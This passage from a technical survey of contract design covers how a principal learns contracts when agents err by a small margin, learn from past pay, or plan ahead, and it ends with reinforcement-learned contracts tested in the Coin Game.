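| Chen and colleagues | any number | identical | outcomes | costlier is better, diminishing returns | m¹¹/ε²⁰ rounds, or T^(20/21) |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | n, unknown | identical | outcomes | n is small | mⁿ·T^(4/5) |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | n, known | distribution of costs | outcomes | bounded density | T^(3/4) |
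| *Binary Actions* | 2, known | any sequence of costs | outcomes | types differ only in cost | T^(2/3) |
| *Binary Actions* | 2, known | one unknown cost | outcomes | type never changes | √T |
| *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* | finite | any distribution | full types | capped payments | √(mT) |
| Høgsgaard | finite | any distribution | sample profit at any share | linear contracts | ln(1/δ)/ε² agents |

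## Agents who err, learn or plan ahead

The learning methods so far assume that the agent takes the best response to the posted contract in every round. This assumption is fragile when effort is continuous, because the agent's utility is flat at its peak. In the success-or-failure task with cost a²/2, an agent with a share of 1/2 does best with an effort of 1/2. An effort of 0.4 gives the agent only 0.005 less, but the success rate falls from 50% to 40% and the principal's profit from 0.25 to 0.20. An error of d in effort lowers the agent's utility by d²/2 but shifts the observed success rate by d. A little carelessness, or a small hope of better pay later, is therefore enough to mislead a principal who treats the data as best responses.

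### Guarding against the worst response

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, let the agent take any action whose utility is less than δ below the best available. They judge a contract by the principal's lowest profit across these actions. In the three-action example, payments of 0, 0 and 3 leave the agent indifferent between actions 2 and 3, so the worst response is action 2, which earns the principal only 2.5. If δ is 0.1, the principal does best by raising the top payment to 3.3. Action 2 is then exactly 0.1 worse for the agent than action 3, which rules it out, and the principal earns 3.25. Because an action exactly δ below the best is excluded, an optimal robust contract always exists, whereas none would exist if the agent only broke exact ties against the principal.

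Guarding against small errors reduces the principal's profit more when effort is continuous. The worst response for the principal to a share β is an effort of about β − √(2δ), and the best share is (1 + √(2δ))/2. With δ = 0.005, the principal should offer 0.55 instead of 0.5 and is guaranteed a profit of about 0.2025. The loss is of order √δ, so reducing it by a factor of ten requires δ to be about a hundred times smaller.

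Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds 2√δ − δ when rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and that some problems with many actions come arbitrarily close to this limit. In the proof, the principal gives the agent a share √δ of her margin, as in the repair of ε-IC contracts. They also show that a robust contract that earns the principal a positive profit must leave the agent at least δ, since otherwise doing nothing would be an acceptable response.

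To find the best robust contract, the principal can guess the agent's best response and the acceptable response that is worst for the principal, then check only n + 1 cases for each guess, where n is the number of actions. Every other action must be either at least δ worse for the agent than the best response or at least as profitable for the principal as the worst acceptable one. Both conditions set an upper limit on the expected payment for the action, so the payment only has to stay within the higher limit. Which limit is higher depends on whether the action's welfare exceeds a single threshold, so once the principal sorts the actions by welfare, there are only n + 1 ways to split them. Without this structure, there could be up to 2ⁿ ways to choose a condition for each action, and in similar problems about committing to a strategy in a game, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard.

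The search therefore takes n²(n + 1) linear programs, which is 36 for three actions and about a million for a grid of 100 effort levels. The linear programs printed in the paper have the two limits swapped, but the surrounding explanation has them right.

A principal who must learn can use the plain grid of payments described earlier. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the grid's regret bound of order T^(1−1/(2m+2)), or T^(7/8) with three outcomes, also holds against the best robust contract. Compared with the best contract for an agent who never errs, the principal may lose another 2√δ per round, or 0.2 when δ is 0.01.

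The proof of the faster rate, T^(m/(m+1)), uses revealed preference, the inequality (P(f) − P(g))·(f − g) ≥ 0. If agents can err by δ, the right-hand side becomes −2δ. Two contracts with the same Minty coordinate can then differ by up to √(2δ) in their outcome probabilities, so these probabilities can again jump by that much and the proof no longer applies.

### Agents who learn from past pay

Someone in a new job may have to learn which level of effort pays best. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study agents who keep a running total of what each action would have earned and rarely take one whose total is far below the highest. Computer scientists call such learning algorithms, including EXP3, mean-based. Over many rounds, the agent earns about as much as it would have by always taking the best single action, so its regret per round goes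 to zero.

In their example, a task is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds. Idling always fails, moderate effort costs the agent 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round. Suppose the principal instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for each success during the first half of the T rounds and nothing afterwards. In the first half, the agent chooses high effort and the principal earns about 1/3 per round. When pay stops, moderate and high effort would each have earned the agent about T/12 so far. Each unpaid round then lowers that total by 1/2 for high effort but only 1/6 for moderate effort, so the agent switches to moderate effort and continues until the total for moderate effort reaches zero, just as the relationship ends. In the second half, the principal earns 1/2 per round without paying anything.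 Its average over all rounds is about 5/12, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

The agent ends up with nothing but has no regret, because no single action would have done better over the whole period.

The gain is larger in the task with cost a²/2. A mean-based agent's effort there equals the average share offered so far, so it falls only gradually once pay stops. The principal does best by giving the agent the entire reward for the first 37% of the rounds (a fraction 1/e) and nothing afterwards. The principal then earns about 0.368 per round on average, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed share, while the agent gets 0.068 instead of 0.125.

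Guruganesh and colleagues prove that offering one fixed contract and then paying nothing is optimal if the principal uses only linear contracts or changes only the overall scale of a payment schedule. If the principal can change the payments in other ways, a different plan may earn more. In one example with four actions, the best plan of this form earns at most 0.753 per round, while another plan earns 0.764. In extreme cases with n actions, the principal earns on the order of n times as much by changing the contract over time as with the best fixed contract. The agent can gain too, because generous early pay induces efficient actions that the agent would not take under the fixed contract.

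The principal also has to know roughly when the relationship will end. No plan can stay a given percentage ahead of the best fixed contract at every possible end date if the latest date is far enough beyond the earliest. The agent has to keep working for a long time without pay, which is more plausible for a simple learning program than for an employee.

A stricter standard of learning, called no swap regret, closes this loophole. An agent that meets it also checks whether it would have done better by replacing one action with another in exactly the rounds where it took the first. In the example, the agent took moderate effort only in the unpaid rounds, so idling instead would have saved 1/6 each time. Against agents with no swap regret, no plan that changes the contract over time beats the best fixed contract in the long run.

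Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out how quickly outcomes approach these long-run results. If the contract never changes, an agent with an average regret of δ per round behaves, on average, like one who errs by δ. A principal who knows only a bound on the agent's regret can then choose a fixed contract that loses at most order √δ per round. If the agent's average swap regret is δ, the principal can gain at most order δ, even by adapting the contract to the agent's algorithm.

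The constants in these bounds depend on a gap G such that, for every action, some contract makes the agent prefer that action to all others by at least G. With eleven evenly spaced effort levels and cost a²/2, G is 0.005. If rewards and payments are at most 1, the bound on the principal's loss is about 57√δ, where δ is the average regret. For δ = 0.001 the bound is 1.8, which is more than the principal could earn. With continuous effort, G is zero and the bounds give no guarantee.

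Sharing the margin gives a better guarantee. The inequalities behind the repair still hold when averaged over the agent's actions, so giving the agent a share √δ of the margin limits the loss to 2√δ whatever G is. This limit is 0.063 in the same case and also holds for continuous effort. The limit on the principal's gain is harder to preserve, because an agent with continuous effort who errs by δ in the principal's favour works harder by √(2δ), so the gain can also be of order √δ.

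Private types weaken the limit further. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions where a seller can exploit a buyer with private information even if the buyer has no swap regret.

### Agents who plan ahead

An agent who works for the same principal repeatedly may also mislead on purpose. Suppose the principal tests shares of 0.5 and 0.7 in the task with cost a²/2 and then adopts the more profitable one. If the agent responded honestly, the principal would earn 0.25 and 0.21 respectively and adopt 0.5. But if the agent reduces effort to 0.4 whenever the share is 0.5, the principal earns only 0.20 at that share and adopts 0.7. The agent gives up 0.005 in each test round with a share of 0.5 and gains 0.12 in every later round.

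The principal can remove most of this incentive by waiting before using the data. Zuo adapts Nika Haghtalab and colleagues' 2022 method for patient agents in leader-follower games. The principal tries a grid of shares in turn and drops those that look clearly worse, but bases every decision on results that are at least D rounds old. The agent values utility in the next round only γ times as much as utility now, with γ below 1. If the agent can get at most 1 per round, the total future gain from a deviation is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) today.

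A deviation of d has an immediate cost. If the marginal cost of effort rises at a rate of at least λ, this cost is at least λd²/2. Zuo writes λd², which is too large by a factor of two: the cost a²/2 has λ = 1, and a deviation of 0.1 costs 0.005, not 0.01. With the correct constant, an agent who plans ahead never deviates by more than

d = √(2γᴰ/(λ(1 − γ))).

To keep d below 1/T, the principal needs a delay of

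D = log(2T²/(λ(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ).

The correction adds only about 69 rounds to the delay when γ is 0.99 and leaves the form of Zuo's result unchanged. If profit has a single smooth peak, regret is at most of order √(T log T) + D log T. The second term arises because the principal keeps posting inferior shares until the data are old enough to use.

Returning buyers can mislead a seller in the same way, by refusing prices below their value. If they don't discount the future at all, the seller cannot learn. Suppose a pricing algorithm earned nearly the maximum from a patient buyer with a value of 1/2. That buyer would have to buy in almost every round, at an average price of at most 1/2. A buyer with a value of 1 could copy this behaviour and keep about 1/2 per round, so the seller would earn at most about half of that buyer's value. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds,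 T, for at least one of the two buyers.

If buyers do discount, the seller can keep the price unchanged for D rounds after a refusal. A buyer with value v who refuses a price p then gives up v − p at once, for later gains worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ). This loss is proportional to v − p rather than to its square, so the delay can be shorter than for effort. The table gives the delays that keep deviations below 1/T when T is a million and λ is 1. The last column gives the order of the principal's regret from waiting, with a grid of about 60 shares.

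| discount factor γ | delay for effort | delay for refused prices | regret from waiting for effort data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 290 | 150 | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 3,300 | 1,800 | 13,000 |
| 0.999 | 35,000 | 21,000 | 140,000 |

The loss from learning the best share without any delay is on the order of 3,700, so with γ = 0.99 the loss from waiting is already larger. The guarantee is most useful for agents who discount heavily or may soon leave.

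It also depends on the cost curve, which makes large deviations costly. This protection disappears at a jump. With payments of 0, 0 and 3 in the three-action example, the agent loses nothing by switching from action 3 to action 2, which reduces the chance of the top outcome from 5/6 to 1/2. No delay makes this switch unattractive, so the principal has to pay more than the minimum for action 3.

An earlier method for identical agents found a general contract by posting only linear ones. Zuo suggests adding a pause to this method too, between collecting the data and using the resulting contract.

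### Contracts trained with reinforcement learning

In many jobs, today's results also determine what the agent can do tomorrow. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a series of steps in which the principal offers a new contract each time. The outcome of each step determines both the payment and the next situation. The agent's best response therefore depends on both the current contract and future pay.

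Both sides learn by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error. For the agent, this value is the expected payment now plus everything else, such as effort costs and future pay. Once the agent's network has estimated the second part, a linear program finds the cheapest payments that make a recommended action the agent's best choice. The algorithm alternates between solving the agent's problem and the principal's. If it solved both exactly, it would need at most T + 1 repetitions in an environment with T steps to reach an equilibrium in which both plans are optimal from every situation onwards.

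Learned values are never exact, and the cheapest payments typically leave the agent indifferent, so a tiny error can change the agent's action. Ivanov and colleagues propose "nudging", adding small payments that favour the recommended action, which lets them bound the principal's loss in terms of the learning errors. The part of the bound due to errors in the agent's values is divided by a measure of how distinct the actions' outcome distributions are. Neighbouring effort levels have almost the same outcome distributions, so the guarantee weakens as the list of efforts becomes finer.

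In tests on randomly generated decision trees, the learned contracts did much better than such bounds suggest. Against an agent who responded exactly, they earned within 1–2% of the optimum without nudging. The principal recommended the optimal action in only about 90% of situations, so most of the mistakes were probably in situations that were rare or mattered little.

A harder test was the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so their total reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal tried to maximize this total with the smallest possible payments and could see the agents' actions, so this experiment did not involve hidden effort. The learned contracts brought the total close to its maximum, with payments of just above 30% of the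 total. A scheme that spent the same budget by paying a constant percentage of rewards did much worse.

An exact best response was too hard to compute in this game, so Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents from scratch against the finished contracts. These agents followed the recommendations in about 80–90% of situations, and the total stayed about the same. That is encouraging, but these agents may miss profitable deviations that stronger agents would find. On a smaller grid, the contracts worked well only with a form of nudging.

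In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) let a principal and two agents learn at the same time. The principal offers both agents the same share of what they produce, without knowing how productive each one is, and the agents can refuse. The principal has to learn more slowly than the agents. Otherwise it would cut the share to zero before they had learned to refuse bad offers, and production would collapse.

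Slower learning was not enough for a principal who cared only about profit. In a version of the Coin Game, this principal and its agents earned a combined 3.4, against 45.5 under a fixed share of 2/3. Tłuczek and colleagues explain that such a principal tends to make offers that barely cover the agents' costs, which gives them little reason to explore or improve. When the principal was also penalized for unequal earnings, the combined earnings again reached 45.5 and were divided more evenly than under the fixed share.

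In a second environment, where agents gather resources, trade and build houses, combined earnings depended heavily on the weight of the inequality penalty. Averaged over five training runs, they were 306 with a weight of 0.1, 152 with a weight of 1, and 181 under the fixed share. The runs with a weight of 0.1 varied widely. The convergence theorem of Ivanov and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of training, because it assumes the agent's problem is fully solved before the principal's contracts change.
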